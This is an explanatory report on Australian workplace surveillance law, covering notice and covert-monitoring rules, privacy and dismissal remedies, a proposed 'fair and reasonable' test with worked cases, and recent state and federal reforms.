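The tort matters for workers because it has no exemption for small businesses or employee records and requires no proof of financial loss. A court can order the defendant to stop and can award damages. The legislation caps damages for distress and similar harm, together with any punitive damages, at $478,550 or the maximum for defamation, whichever is higher. Most awards are likely to be far smaller. An adult must generally sue within a year of learning of the invasion and within three years of the invasion itself, so a worker who discovers a recording four years after it was made is normally too late.

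Employers can weaken a privacy claim by telling staff about the monitoring. The law firm Macpherson Kelley advises that a worker may find it harder to show a reasonable expectation of privacy if clear and lawful policies permitted the surveillance. This argument is stronger for a camera in an office corridor than for a microphone in someone's home, and it does not work against a worker's partner or child who never saw the policy.

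### Notice and covert monitoring in New South Wales and the ACT

The most detailed rules on hidden monitoring are in New South Wales' *Workplace Surveillance Act 2005*. It covers cameras, computer monitoring, and devices whose primary purpose is to track location. Employers must give each employee written notice at least 14 days before the monitoring starts, or before a new employee's first day if it is already running. An email is enough. The notice must state:

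- the kind of monitoring
- how the employer will carry it out
- when it will start
- whether it will be continuous or intermittent
- whether it will last for a set period or indefinitely.

Cameras must be visible, with signs at the entrances, and a tracked vehicle must carry a notice. Computer monitoring must follow a policy, and the employer must have told the employee about the policy in a way that makes it reasonable to assume they understand it.

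The Act defines covert surveillance as monitoring an employee at work without meeting these requirements. Whether monitoring is covert therefore depends on the notice rather than on what the employee knows. If an employer mentions keystroke logging in a meeting but never gives written notice, the logging is legally covert even though everyone knows about it. The logging is not covert if the employer sends a proper notice and explains its policy clearly, even if some staff never read the email.

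An employer that wants to monitor covertly must apply to a magistrate and give reasons for suspecting that particular employees are involved in unlawful activity at work. The magistrate must consider how serious the activity is and whether the monitoring would intrude unduly on anyone's privacy. Permission normally lasts no more than 30 days and can never cover monitoring of work performance. An approved supervisor sees the recordings first and may give the employer only the parts that concern unlawful activity. Afterwards the employer must report to the magistrate, who must ensure that the monitored employees are told unless there is good reason not to.

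Secret monitoring without permission is an offence, with a maximum fine of 50 penalty units, or $5,500. An employer has a limited defence if it monitored solely to keep the workplace secure and told staff in writing beforehand. An employer that breaks the rules also cannot use the recordings for ordinary discipline, which may matter more to a large company than the fine.

The Act still allows a lot of intrusive monitoring. Employers do not have to explain why they are monitoring or get workers' agreement. Once they have notified workers of the monitoring, they can use the records for any legitimate purpose related to employment or the business, so they can later use footage from a camera installed for safety as evidence of slow work. Listening devices come under a separate state law, and a chest strap that measures heart rate does not clearly fall into any of the Act's three categories.

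Two further gaps concern laptops. The Teams location feature may not count as tracking, because a laptop's primary purpose is not to record where it is, though it could still count as computer monitoring. The Act also generally bans the use of work surveillance devices on off-duty employees, but it makes an exception for monitoring the use of equipment the employer provides. The notice rules cover only employees at work, so an employer may be able to record someone doing personal banking on a work laptop at night without giving the notice required during the day.

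Like the New South Wales law, the Australian Capital Territory's *Workplace Privacy Act 2011* requires employers to give 14 days' written notice of monitoring and to get a court's authority before covertly monitoring workers to investigate unlawful activity. But the notice must also explain how the employer may use the records, and employers must consult workers about the monitoring. The Act's definition of workers includes independent contractors, whereas the New South Wales law mainly covers employees.

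### Private conversations and activities elsewhere

My Business, an employers' advice site, explains that most other states and territories regulate types of surveillance device rather than workplaces. Their laws apply to employers as they do to anyone else. The union IEU Victoria Tasmania complained in 2024 that Victoria had no specific laws on employers breaching employees' privacy.

Victoria's main law, the Surveillance Devices Act 1999, prohibits people from recording or listening to a private conversation they are not part of unless every party consents, expressly or by implication. A similar rule applies to filming a private activity. A conversation is private if the circumstances suggest that the people talking want only each other to hear it, unless they should reasonably expect someone else to overhear. The test for activities is much the same, except that nothing done outside a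 building counts as private.

Under this test, two colleagues talking behind a closed door are probably having a private conversation, while a cashier serving customers is not engaged in a private activity. But an employer can change what people should expect. If a sign in a meeting room warns of microphones, conversations there may no longer be private in the legal sense. Farthing and colleagues identified how these definitions apply to modern ways of working as one of the legal issues for reform. The definitions are hard to apply to someone working alone at a kitchen table, for example, because the work may not be private even though the room is.

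Victoria also requires express or implied consent for location tracking. Maurice Blackburn's *Surveillance in the workplace* explains that a tracker on a vehicle needs the agreement of the person in control of it. The Act's restrictions on devices that monitor computer use apply only to law enforcement officers, so the Act mostly does not cover an employer that logs keystrokes or takes screenshots. Victorian public sector workers have some extra protection from state privacy principles, which OVIC (2024), the state's information commissioner, discussed in its submission to the parliamentary inquiry.

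Queensland's Invasion of Privacy Act 1971 restricts listening devices but has no general rules on cameras, tracking or computer monitoring. Federal law prohibits intercepting a communication as it passes over a telecommunications system, according to Mondaq's *Is it legal for employers to monitor employees using surveillance devices*. This includes tapping a phone call, but state law usually covers the use of a microphone that picks up one side of the call from across the room.

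The strictest limits apply to changing rooms and toilets. In New South Wales, an employer may not monitor employees there even with notice, and a magistrate cannot authorise it. Victoria bans cameras and listening devices in workplace toilets, washrooms, change rooms and lactation rooms, even if workers consent. In Queensland, secretly filming someone undressing can be a crime under the general criminal code. If the fast-food chain in the October report put working cameras in its changing rooms, as The News International relayed, it probably broke the law in any of these states, so the example points more to a failure to obey or enforce the law than to a gap in it.

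### Consent by contract or policy

In March, Farthing and colleagues called the agreement that employers obtain through contract clauses and policies "fictitious consent", because workers who refuse risk their jobs. Similarly, the Full Bench in *Lee v Superior Wood* considered that any consent the sawmill worker gave after the company threatened him with discipline or dismissal would probably not have been genuine. That reasoning should help workers whose employers demand fingerprints or face scans, because the Privacy Act requires consent for sensitive information. It helps less with keystroke counts, because the Privacy Act doesn't require consent for them and the New South Wales law requires only notice.

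A contract clause therefore has different effects under different laws. In Victoria, it can provide the consent needed to record audio lawfully, if it clearly covers audio and everyone in the conversation has agreed. In New South Wales, it can serve as notice only if it includes the required details. Under the privacy tort, it mainly affects how much privacy the worker could reasonably expect.

*Practical tips for modern workplace surveillance*, from the law firm Mallesons, advises that monitoring for a legitimate purpose is lawful if the employer has properly notified staff. Ai Group (2024), an employers' association, told the Victorian inquiry that employers need monitoring to meet their duties on safety, sexual harassment and record-keeping, and that surveillance laws must not stop them from doing so. If a bank had to switch off its fraud controls whenever an employee withdrew consent,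 employees who were stealing might be the most likely to withdraw it.

That is a good reason not to give every worker a veto, but it does not make a vague clause meaningful. Some employers' lawyers recommend more than the law requires. Clayton Utz advises employers in every state to keep monitoring proportionate to their needs and to explain how and why they use it. Edward Santow of HTI has argued that the uncertainty hurts employers too, because they often "don't know where the line is" (quoted in Information Age's *Laws not keeping pace with workplace surveillance*).

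### What dismissal and discrimination law can reach

An employee who claims unfair dismissal must apply to the Fair Work Commission within 21 days of being dismissed. They must normally have worked for the employer for at least six months, or a year if the employer has fewer than 15 staff. The Commission can order the employer to take the worker back or to pay compensation of up to 26 weeks' pay, with a further cap for high earners. It does not award compensation for distress.

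A worker can still lose a case even if the employer recorded them unlawfully. The Commission is not bound by the ordinary rules of evidence, so it can decide whether to consider the recording. In a review published by the NPSA, a British government security agency, the law firm Dentons found that most of the Australian cases it examined involved video surveillance, social media misuse or excessive personal use of company computers. Dentons added that employees may have limited expectations of privacy because the employee records exemption is so broad.

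The Fair Work Act also prohibits employers from punishing workers for reasons such as union membership or making a complaint about their job. This protects people who are still employed. If an employer searched the office chat for union supporters and then cut their shifts, this rule would prohibit the cut in shifts but not the search.

Discrimination law can apply if a tool treats some groups worse than others, for example if a face scanner repeatedly locks out workers with dark skin. Workers can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which investigates and conciliates complaints about age, disability, race and sex discrimination. If conciliation fails, they can go to court. They would need evidence of how the tool affected them, which is hard to get if they do not know the tool exists.

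### One laptop in three cities

Suppose a company with offices in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane has an annual turnover of $20 million. It installs software on the laptops of three payroll officers who work from home. The software records their screens all day and sometimes switches on the microphone. Their contracts say only that the company "may monitor the use of its systems". One afternoon, each laptop records the officer's partner discussing a medical test.

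| | Sydney | Melbourne | Brisbane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the screen | Probably an offence, because the clause lacks the details a notice must include | Probably lawful under state law, which does not restrict computer monitoring by employers | Probably lawful under state law, for the same reason |
| Recording the partner's conversation | Probably an offence without the speakers' consent | Probably an offence without the speakers' consent | Probably an offence, unless the speakers should have expected it |
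| Who can act on a breach of state law | The officer or their union can prosecute over the screen recording; police can investigate the audio | Police | Police |

The Sydney officer has the clearest case. The clause does not say how or when the company will monitor, so the screen recording is covert surveillance under the 2005 Act. A magistrate could not have authorised it if the company's aim was to check productivity. The officer can start a prosecution personally, which is unusual, or, if they belong to a union, ask its secretary to start one. But a conviction would lead to a fine paid to the state, not compensation for the officer.

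In Melbourne and Brisbane, the officers would have to focus on the audio recording. The company might argue that they consented by signing the contract, but few people would understand from a clause about using "systems" that a microphone will record their home. The clause also cannot bind the partner. All three officers could report the audio recording to the police, as happened in the Safetrac case. A conviction can bring a fine or, for an individual, prison, but the police decide whether to investigate, and prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

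The federal options are the same in all three cities. Each officer can complain to the OAIC, normally after first complaining to the company. The company would reply that the recordings are employee records, and on the reasoning in *Madzikanda* that argument might succeed for the screen recordings. The officer could answer that the company collected the information without proper notice. The partner has a simpler complaint, because the employee records exemption covers only the company's relationship with its own employees. The OAIC can try to settle the complaint or order the company to pay compensation or stop the conduct. If the company turned over $2 million, it would probably be exempt, and neither the officer nor the partner could use this route.

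Either the officer or the partner could instead sue under the privacy tort, whatever the company's size. A court might well consider it a serious intrusion to record a medical conversation at home, especially if somebody at the company listened to the recording. It would be less likely to take that view of screenshots of payroll spreadsheets. The claimant would also have to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. The company might say that it bought the software to record screens and did not realise that the microphone was on by default.

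If the company dismissed an officer over the recordings, the officer could apply to the Fair Work Commission for reinstatement or compensation. An officer who keeps the job cannot ask the Commission to rule on whether the recording was fair. Many officers would start by asking their employer or union to have the software removed, since that costs nothing and a lawsuit could cost more than they would recover.

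## The report's proposed test of fair and reasonable monitoring

HTI's proposal would let workers who still have their jobs ask the Fair Work Commission whether their employer's monitoring is fair. Under current law, whether monitoring is legal depends mostly on notice, consent and the type of device. Under the proposed test, the employer would need a good enough reason for the monitoring, even if the worker has signed a contract that permits it.

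### The parts of the proposal

HTI's central recommendation is to add a requirement to the Fair Work Act that monitoring be "fair and reasonable". The requirement would apply to the monitoring itself, so a worker could challenge a keystroke counter without waiting for it to lead to a warning or dismissal.

HTI also wants employers to be required to justify monitoring and consult staff about it, according to The News International. In New South Wales, an employer must currently tell staff that it will log their keystrokes, but it doesn't have to say why. A duty to justify monitoring would require the employer to name a purpose and explain how the logging serves it. Workers could then challenge purpose creep more easily, by comparing a new use of the data with the original stated purpose.

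Consultation helps most before the employer has bought the tool. Modern awards already require employers to consult over major changes in technology, but only after they have made a definite decision, and only if the change is likely to have significant effects such as job losses or different hours. New monitoring software may have no such effect at first. In March, Farthing and colleagues imagined a clothing store that sends staff a policy on facial recognition and installs the cameras at the staff entrance the next day. When a worker objects, the manager suggests looking for another job. The store has given notice, but staff have had no chance to propose swipe cards instead. A federal parliamentary committee had already recommended that employers consult workers on surveillance measures and data, according to iTnews' *HR uses of AI may be classified "high-risk" in Australia*.

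The dedicated complaints channel could resemble the one the Commission already runs for bullying. Workers who are still in the job can ask for an order to stop the bullying, but the Commission cannot award them money. On that model, a home worker could ask for an order to switch off a microphone. Parliament would have to decide whether the Commission could also award compensation for unfair monitoring, and who could apply. Contractors can use the bullying scheme, which sets a precedent for including them.

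Modern awards and enterprise agreements would add detail for particular workplaces. Basic Rights Queensland, a community legal service, has published a model clause that commits an employer to "reasonable, necessary, and proportionate" surveillance. An employer and a union could adopt it without waiting for parliament, but its wording is about as general as HTI's test. A more specific clause would settle arguments in advance. A transport agreement, for example, could let managers replay a driver's route after a crash or a customer complaint but bar them from using it to time lunch breaks. Regulators could give similar examples in guidance for employers that have no agreement.

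Emotion recognition is an obvious candidate for the minister's power to ban products, because HTI objects to the technology itself as well as to particular uses of it. Farthing and colleagues argued that even if the tools made no mistakes, facial recognition running throughout a working day would unjustifiably interfere with privacy. A keystroke logger would be harder to ban outright, because it can also help a bank investigate a break-in to its systems.

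### The human rights reasoning

HTI took its standard from international human rights law, which protects privacy but allows limits on it for good reasons. No international convention deals specifically with workplace surveillance, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into workplace surveillance*, so HTI used the general method for judging limits on rights. Farthing and colleagues set it out in three steps:

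1. Purpose. The employer must have a legitimate aim, such as safety or checking that people do their jobs. Employers have fairly wide discretion, but it is not enough that someone is on work time. Finding out a worker's religion or sexual orientation is not a legitimate aim.
2. Impact. The employer must consider which rights the monitoring affects. The law permits some limits on privacy, but none on absolute rights. Monitoring workers to stop them leaving the premises, for example, could be a form of arbitrary detention, which no purpose can justify.
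3. Justification. Any limit on a right must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

Monitoring is reasonable if it is rationally connected to its purpose. An employer cannot justify cameras in company cars by the need to secure its laptops, for example. Monitoring is necessary if no less invasive method would achieve the purpose. Whether it is proportionate depends on how likely and severe the harm is compared with the purpose, whether there are safeguards such as a way to challenge an AI-informed decision, and whether some groups suffer more than others. Farthing and colleagues gave the example of neurodiverse workers, whose expressions an emotion recognition tool may misread.

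Monitoring has to pass every step of the test. A tool with an excellent purpose fails if a less intrusive one would work as well. Even the least intrusive tool available fails if it does serious harm for a trivial benefit.

### The test promised for the Privacy Act

The federal government has promised a fair and reasonable test for the Privacy Act too. The version that Farthing and colleagues quoted in March lists seven matters that a decision-maker may consider, most of which correspond to a step in the human rights test.

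| | Human rights test | Matters proposed for the Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The employer has a legitimate aim | Whether the organisation reasonably needs the information for its functions and activities |
| Impact | Which rights the monitoring limits, and whether any of them is absolute | The kind, sensitivity and amount of information; the risk of unjustified harm |
| Justification | The limit is reasonable, necessary and proportionate | Whether the impact on privacy is proportionate to the benefit |
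| No direct equivalent | | What the person would reasonably expect; the best interests of a child; the objects of the Act |

The two tests could still give different results. An employer has to pass every step of the human rights test, but the Privacy Act list contains factors to weigh together, so under that list a large benefit might excuse an employer that ignored a less intrusive method. The list also includes what people reasonably expect, and Farthing and colleagues accepted that an employer's own notices and policies influence this. An employer could therefore strengthen its case for constant screen recording by announcing it. If parliament copied this factor into the Fair Work Act, the Commission would need to ask what workers are entitled to expect, not only what their employer has told them to expect.

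The government released a draft bill, the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026, for comment on 31 August, and submissions closed on 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) describes the bill as "subject to further consideration by government", so the wording may change before a vote.

The government promised in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) that the test would stop companies from collecting more information than they need. It also promised stronger standards for consent, without hidden terms or "take-it-or-leave-it conditions". Many employment contracts are offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. According to Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, organisations would have to show that their handling of information is objectively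 fair instead of relying on consent and long privacy notices.

HTI's test in the Fair Work Act could share criteria with the Privacy Act test, but the two would apply to different situations. The Privacy Act generally applies to information an organisation collects for a record, so an employer that only watches live video may fall outside it. The young woman who had to stay on Zoom all day might get no help from the Privacy Act unless somebody recorded the calls, but a rule about monitoring would clearly cover her. The Privacy Act would be more useful to people who do not work for the employer, such as a partner whose voice the laptop picks up.

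The three cases below apply the human rights steps to particular tools. The outcomes are analysis, not law, and a small difference in the facts could change any of them.

### Tracking miners underground

A mining company gives every underground worker a tag that reports which part of the mine they are in, so that the company can find people after a rockfall and warn anyone approaching a hazard.

The purpose is plainly legitimate, since the company has a duty to keep its workers safe. The tags limit privacy, because they also reveal who takes long breaks and who spends time with the union delegate, but they do not affect any absolute right. They are reasonable if they can serve that safety purpose, so they must keep working when a rockfall cuts the power.

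The obvious alternative is a board at the entrance where miners hang a token on their way in. The board shows who is underground but not where they are, so it cannot replace the tags in an emergency. As for proportionality, the tags may save someone's life. The company can also limit the harm by showing positions only to the control room and deleting them after each shift unless there has been an incident, so the system would probably pass the test.

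If a manager later used the same records to rank miners by their time at the rock face, the company would have to justify this new purpose. This use would probably fail on necessity, because the company could measure output without tracking individuals around the mine.

Farthing and colleagues drew a similar boundary in an example about delivery vans. The company uses GPS to plan routes and speed up emergency responses. Managers review the data only for training or after a safety incident, with input from drivers. Drivers who also use the van privately can switch off the tracker after hours. HTI considered this arrangement likely to be legitimate.

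### Automatic office location in Teams

The Teams location feature is harder to judge because employers can use it for different purposes and in different modes. Microsoft's stated purpose, helping colleagues meet, is legitimate, and the feature is rationally connected to it. The loss of privacy is small because Teams shows only an office or building and clears the location after working hours.

Whether the monitoring is necessary depends on the mode. Ask mode relies on volunteers, so an employer that chose the opt-out Inform mode would have to explain why volunteers are not enough, which would be difficult if the main benefit is arranging lunch.

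An employer might instead use the feature to enforce office days. This purpose is also legitimate, but the feature suits it badly because workers can change their location by hand. Location tracking may also be unnecessary, as Farthing and colleagues argued that a sign-in system is enough to record which days people attend. However, a sign-in system that uses door passes and stores the minute of every arrival for years is more intrusive than a building name that disappears each evening. A daily tick on a list is less intrusive than either.

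Even this limited information could endanger some workers. Robert Potter, national secretary of the Australian Services Union, warned a federal parliamentary committee about perpetrators of domestic violence gaining access to workplace tracking, according to the Parliament of Australia. Workers at risk of this should be able to opt out without explaining why.

The feature would probably pass if workers opted in and managers did not use it to check attendance, but would probably fail if the employer shared locations by default to enforce office days. According to *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels* (Rijo, 2026), the draft privacy bill would classify "500-metre location data" as sensitive. A building name or a miner's position is usually more precise than that, so employers covered by the Privacy Act might need a stronger justification for collecting either.

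### Continuous audio recording at home

In the last case, a company records everything a home worker's laptop microphone picks up all day, to check that the worker is working. Safetrac did much the same. Managing performance is a legitimate purpose, so the company would probably pass the first step.

The recording would almost certainly fail the test. Its impact is severe, since the microphone also picks up family members and clients. It is only weakly connected to its purpose, because a silent hour could mean careful reading or a nap. Necessity is the clearest problem. Farthing and colleagues wrote that employers do not need audio recordings to find out whether people complete their tasks, because they can review the work itself. Even if they couldn't, the recording would probably be disproportionate, since it intrudes on a whole household for a modest gain in supervision.

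Neither a signed contract nor a clearer policy like the one Safetrac later adopted would make the recording fair and reasonable, because the family would still lose its privacy.

Narrower recording could pass the test. HTI considered it likely to be legitimate for a customer service company to record hotline calls for training if it told both workers and customers. A company that suspected a home worker of selling client data would have a stronger purpose for recording than one checking effort, but it would still have to explain why it needed audio from the room when it could check which files the worker had opened.

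### What employers and unions have said

Information Age's article on the October report quoted evidence from two unions but no employer group. EconoTimes and The News International didn't quote an employer group either. The closest statement of an employers' position is Ai Group's 2024 submission to the Victorian inquiry, which predates HTI's proposal.

Some union demands overlap with HTI's, though the unions were not necessarily responding to its report. Two weeks before HTI published, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026) reported that the Australian Services Union had called for a worker-first approach and more transparency in a submission to the parliamentary committee on AI. In November, according to Sugue, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) asked the same committee for a regulator with enforcement powers. Such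 a regulator would go further than a complaints channel. The objections below are based on the design of HTI's proposal, not on any group's published reply to it.

### Would the test work for employers?

An employer cannot tell from the words "fair and reasonable" whether it may count keystrokes. Two members of the Commission might decide similar cases differently, at least until an appeal settled the point. But employers already have to meet standards like this. For example, the Commission decides whether a dismissal was "harsh, unjust or unreasonable", and decades of cases have shown employers roughly what that means. Clayton Utz already advises employers to make sure their monitoring is reasonable and to carry out regular risk assessments.

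Precedents take years to build up, however, and most of HTI's examples are easy cases. Awards and guidance would have to deal with common but disputed practices, such as taking a screenshot every ten minutes. Parliament could also ban a practice outright where there is nothing to weigh up, as some states do with cameras in changing rooms.

Duplication is a more serious problem, because the proposal could add a layer of law without removing any. The Victorian inquiry concluded that the Fair Work Act preserves the state's power to regulate workplace surveillance. If Victoria kept that power, a large company in Melbourne would have to satisfy the new federal test, the Privacy Act and Victoria's own rules. HTI wants consistent protections across the country, but that would depend on the states' cooperation. The federal and state standards could at least match, and an employer might then be able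 to write one assessment for both governments. The ADM+S Centre reported that the Victorian inquiry wanted employers to demonstrate that surveillance is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate".

A small business has no privacy team to write an assessment, and many have never had to follow the Privacy Act. But a café owner with one visible camera over the till could justify it in two sentences. The test is meant to require a much better explanation from an owner who wants software to score the waiters' tone of voice. The harder problem is that small firms may not know everything their software does by default, including whether it switches on a microphone. A short official checklist would help, like the one small businesses already have for dismissing staff.

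Nobody knows how many workers would use the complaints channel. Australia has more than 14 million workers, so one complaint a year for every 10,000 workers would mean about 1,400 cases, and one for every 1,000 about 14,000. Parliament could reduce the number of cases by requiring workers to raise the problem with their employer first, or by letting the Commission decide one case for everyone under the same system. A single ruling on Woolworths' Framework, for example, could have replaced hundreds of individual complaints.

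### Would it help workers who do not know?

The channel could also receive too few complaints, because workers cannot challenge monitoring they do not know about. Safetrac's staff had no reason to complain about the microphones until they discovered the recordings. Workers who do know may stay silent for fear of losing their jobs, even though the Fair Work Act bans employers from punishing them for complaining.

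The duties to justify monitoring and consult workers would partly solve this problem, because an employer would have to meet them before anyone complained. Staff would then know which tools were in use and could object early. iTnews reported that the other parliamentary committee recommended a legal right to an explanation of how an employer uses AI. That right would help workers who suspect they are being monitored but cannot prove it.

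An employer that wants to hide its software would probably skip the consultation too. The ministerial power does not depend on complaints, but it would remove only the worst products, and employers can secretly use ordinary ones. To find hidden monitoring, an inspector would need the power to examine an employer's systems before any worker complains. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal workplace inspectorate, already investigates underpaid wages on its own initiative, and parliament could let it investigate workplace monitoring in a similar way. The ACTU's proposed regulator could also do this if its enforcement powers included inspections.

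## Safety law, state laws and a federal AI regulator as other ways to limit monitoring

Governments can also limit monitoring without the change HTI proposes to the Fair Work Act. New South Wales has passed a safety law that covers excessive monitoring, Victoria has proposed a workplace surveillance law, and the federal government plans an AI regulator. As the Prime Minister described it, the regulator would supervise the companies that build advanced AI, not the employers that use it.

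### Monitoring as a safety hazard

Every Australian state and territory requires businesses to protect workers from harm as far as is reasonably practicable. A business must weigh how likely and serious the harm is against the available precautions and their cost. The duty covers physical and mental health and protects both employees and contractors. Employers must also look for psychosocial hazards, which are features of work that can cause psychological harm, such as impossible workloads or bullying, and remove or reduce them.

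Monitoring can be a hazard of this kind, and a 2024 code of practice for federal agencies and some national companies lists intrusive surveillance as one. Monitoring can also make other hazards worse, for example when a pick-rate target speeds up the work and gives workers less say in how they do it.

In early 2025, a House of Representatives committee reported on the digital transformation of workplaces. Safe Work Australia, the national body that develops model safety laws, told the committee that employers should manage the risks of new software in the same way as those of "guarding machinery", according to the Parliament of Australia. Safe Work Australia published guidance in July 2026. Its position was that new or altered AI tools may introduce or change safety risks, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*.

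Unlike an unguarded blade, a worker's dread of a low score is not visible to an inspector, so employers have to ask staff about psychological risks. Safety law already requires employers to consult workers about changes that may affect health or safety. An employer that installs a stressful scoring system without consulting them may therefore be breaking the law, even where no statute mentions AI.

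The committee received evidence that some safety tools had themselves become a risk. Toll Transport put cameras in its vehicles to detect tired or distracted drivers. The cameras shone infrared beams into drivers' eyes for up to 12 hours at a stretch, although few studies had examined the health effects. The Transport Workers' Union attributed the deaths of 18 gig workers in transport since 2018 to conditions that included AI-driven pressure to deliver quickly, though road crashes usually have several causes.

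The committee also heard what appears to be a fuller account of the young woman who had to stay on Zoom all day. Her manager moved her into separate breakout rooms, where he sexually harassed and bullied her. Safety law covers both the harassment and the monitoring, so an inspector would not have to decide which one harmed her.

Safety law is less useful when monitoring invades privacy without endangering anyone's health. For example, a hidden microphone causes no stress until somebody finds it. A regulator could argue that workers were likely to find it and suffer as a result, as some of Safetrac's staff did, but this is harder to prove than the effect of a target that workers see every day.

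### The New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act

New South Wales was the first Australian jurisdiction to include these risks in its safety statute. Its parliament "narrowly passed" the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill on 12 February 2026, according to Zhang, Handisurya and Budhwani (2026), in *Australia*. A digital work system is an algorithm, AI, automation or an online platform used in work. Zhang and colleagues say the law also covers wearable monitoring devices, which the state's surveillance statute does not clearly include.

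The Act places a general duty on businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that their digital work systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk. Section 21A adds a more specific duty for software that allocates work. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* explains that businesses must assess and control risks such as excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions.

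A business still has these duties if it buys the software from another company. Holding Redlich advises that the business remains responsible for the safety risks even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work automatically. A supermarket that rents a rostering program would therefore need to understand it well enough to tell whether it overloads workers. LSJ expects compliance to depend partly on whether businesses can explain how their systems allocate work in practice.

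The Act does not ban secret monitoring or require an employer to announce each tool, but its enforcement could still reveal hidden tools. SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, can inspect workplaces and order changes. LSJ expects the regulator to carry out more audits of whole systems on its own initiative. An auditor who asks for a list of a company's digital work systems might learn of a scoring program that staff don't know about.

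It is less clear when employers must comply. As introduced, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) let the government set the start date, but members amended the timing before the bill passed. Holding Redlich said the Act received assent on 18 February and SafeWork's power to issue guidelines began then. It said the government could start the two new duties by proclamation, without waiting for the guidelines, but Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* said most of the changes could start no earlier than a month after SafeWork issued the guidelines. Neither firm gave a start date for the duties, so an employer in December 2026 cannot assume they apply just because the Act has passed. The older duties on psychosocial hazards still apply.

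Most other states and territories follow the national model safety law. A review of that model came out in October 2026, giving ministers a chance to decide whether to copy the New South Wales duties.

### Union inspections and employers' objections

Businesses objected most strongly to the inspection power. Under the Act, a union official with a safety entry permit who suspects a breach can require reasonable help to access and inspect the relevant digital work system. OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026* reports that late amendments require officials to give 48 hours' notice and follow SafeWork's access guidelines. Officials cannot use the power until those guidelines are in place.

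The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, and other employer groups opposed giving unions access to company systems, which can hold trade secrets and personal information as well as rosters. Go To Court, a legal services firm, gives the example of law firms having to show union officials systems that contain confidential client information.

This is a serious objection because a firm still has a duty to its clients when a union investigates its workloads. But the official needs to know how the software assigns and times tasks, which the firm can often demonstrate with test data or with the clients' names removed. SafeWork's guidelines could require firms to do this. If the same database holds client files and performance scores, separating them may be slow and expensive, especially for a small firm.

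Employers' advisers have focused on preparation. In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, Greenwood (2026) told members of the employers' group Business NSW that the Act expands permit holders' duties as well as their rights. The law firm Ashurst recommended that employers assess the risks of each system now and check every entry notice carefully once the entry power is in force.

Mark Morey, secretary of Unions NSW, called the law a "breakthrough for hundreds of thousands of workers". It may well be one for workers under a visible scoring system, because an official can examine the targets without any worker having to complain by name. The law is weaker against hidden monitoring, because the official must already suspect a breach and the employer has two days to switch the monitoring off. Invoices and system logs may still show that it was there.

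Go To Court notes that the state must review the changes after 12 months in force. By then SafeWork should be able to count how often officials used the power and determine whether any confidential information leaked, which would provide evidence on part of the employers' objection.

### Victoria's plan for a surveillance statute

Victoria's parliamentary inquiry, which reported in May 2025, made 18 recommendations. It called for a law specifically on workplace monitoring, requiring employers to justify a camera or keystroke logger even if it did not harm anyone's health.

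On 18 November 2025 the state government supported 15 of the 18 in principle, according to the law firm HFW. One of these would require human oversight of automated decisions that use surveillance data and could significantly affect workers. Gadens' *Australia's evolving AI governance landscape* (2026) lists two more of the reforms, which would require monitoring to be reasonable and proportionate and employers to give 14 days' written notice before introducing it.

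The notice rule would mainly bring Victoria into line with New South Wales. The proportionality rule would go further than the New South Wales surveillance statute and resembles HTI's proposed test, but as state law it would protect only workers in Victoria.

The government added detail in July 2026. In Premier of Victoria's *Big Tech Must Stop Spying On Workers At Work*, it promised the country's toughest workplace surveillance laws and set out several limits:

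- Employers could collect biometric data only if they had no less intrusive option.
- They could not use biometric data to read emotions without a legitimate reason, such as detecting fatigue in truck drivers.
- They could not use AI to track things like toilet breaks, a limp or a pregnancy without a specific and legitimate purpose.

The biometric rule would make many fingerprint clocks legally doubtful, because a swipe card also records when a shift starts. An employer might answer that workers can clock in for each other with borrowed cards, which they can't do with a fingerprint scanner. A bill would need to specify how well the card has to work to count as an "option". If it must work exactly as well as the scanner, the rule will prevent very little biometric monitoring.

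The exception for legitimate reasons matters even more for emotion recognition. Fatigue detection looks for signs such as drooping eyelids and can prevent a fatal crash. But a call centre could claim that good service is also a legitimate reason to use software that scores its agents' voices for anger. Parliament could close this gap by listing the permitted uses, but it would have to amend the list as technology changes.

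Unions in Victoria had asked for a dedicated law for years. Employers were warier. Ai Group was concerned that surveillance laws could interfere with safety, which the exception for truck drivers partly addresses.

The Premier's statement only promised that Labor would introduce laws, and Victoria's fixed election date, 28 November 2026, was four months away. Any bill that parliament had not passed by the election would have lapsed, and the new government would have to introduce it again. That government could give enforcement to WorkSafe Victoria, the state safety regulator, which already inspects workplaces, or to the state's information commissioner, who knows more about privacy.

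A notice rule would directly expose monitoring by employers who obey it, because staff would learn about a tool two weeks before it started and could challenge it. Someone would still have to catch employers who broke the law by ignoring the rule. Research by a Queensland University of Technology centre, which the House committee cited, found that "all but one" of the popular monitoring products it examined could run covertly. The share was lower in StandOut CV's comparison, but employers that want to hide their monitoring can buy software to do it.

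### What the House committee recommended

The House committee's report covered more of the problem than either state's measure. It accepted that monitoring can be legitimate and recommended that the federal government review the Privacy Act and the Fair Work Act in order to:

- ban high-risk uses of worker data, including passing it to technology developers
- prohibit the sale of workers' data to third parties
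- require meaningful consultation and transparency about surveillance and the data that workplace AI uses
- let the Fair Work Commission handle disputes over breaches of workers' privacy.

It also asked for more consistent state laws, an explicit ban on using surveillance in relation to protected attributes such as pregnancy or political opinion, and a safety code of practice limiting workplace AI. iTnews reported that employers would have to disclose their use of AI and could not let it make final decisions without human oversight. OHS Reps' *AI and the Future of Work* adds that people affected by AI decisions would have a way to challenge them.

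The ban on passing data to developers would affect ordinary software contracts. A vendor that hosts a company's recordings may also want to train its next model on them. The ban could stop the training, but if parliament drafted it too broadly, it might also stop the vendor from storing the files or fixing faults.

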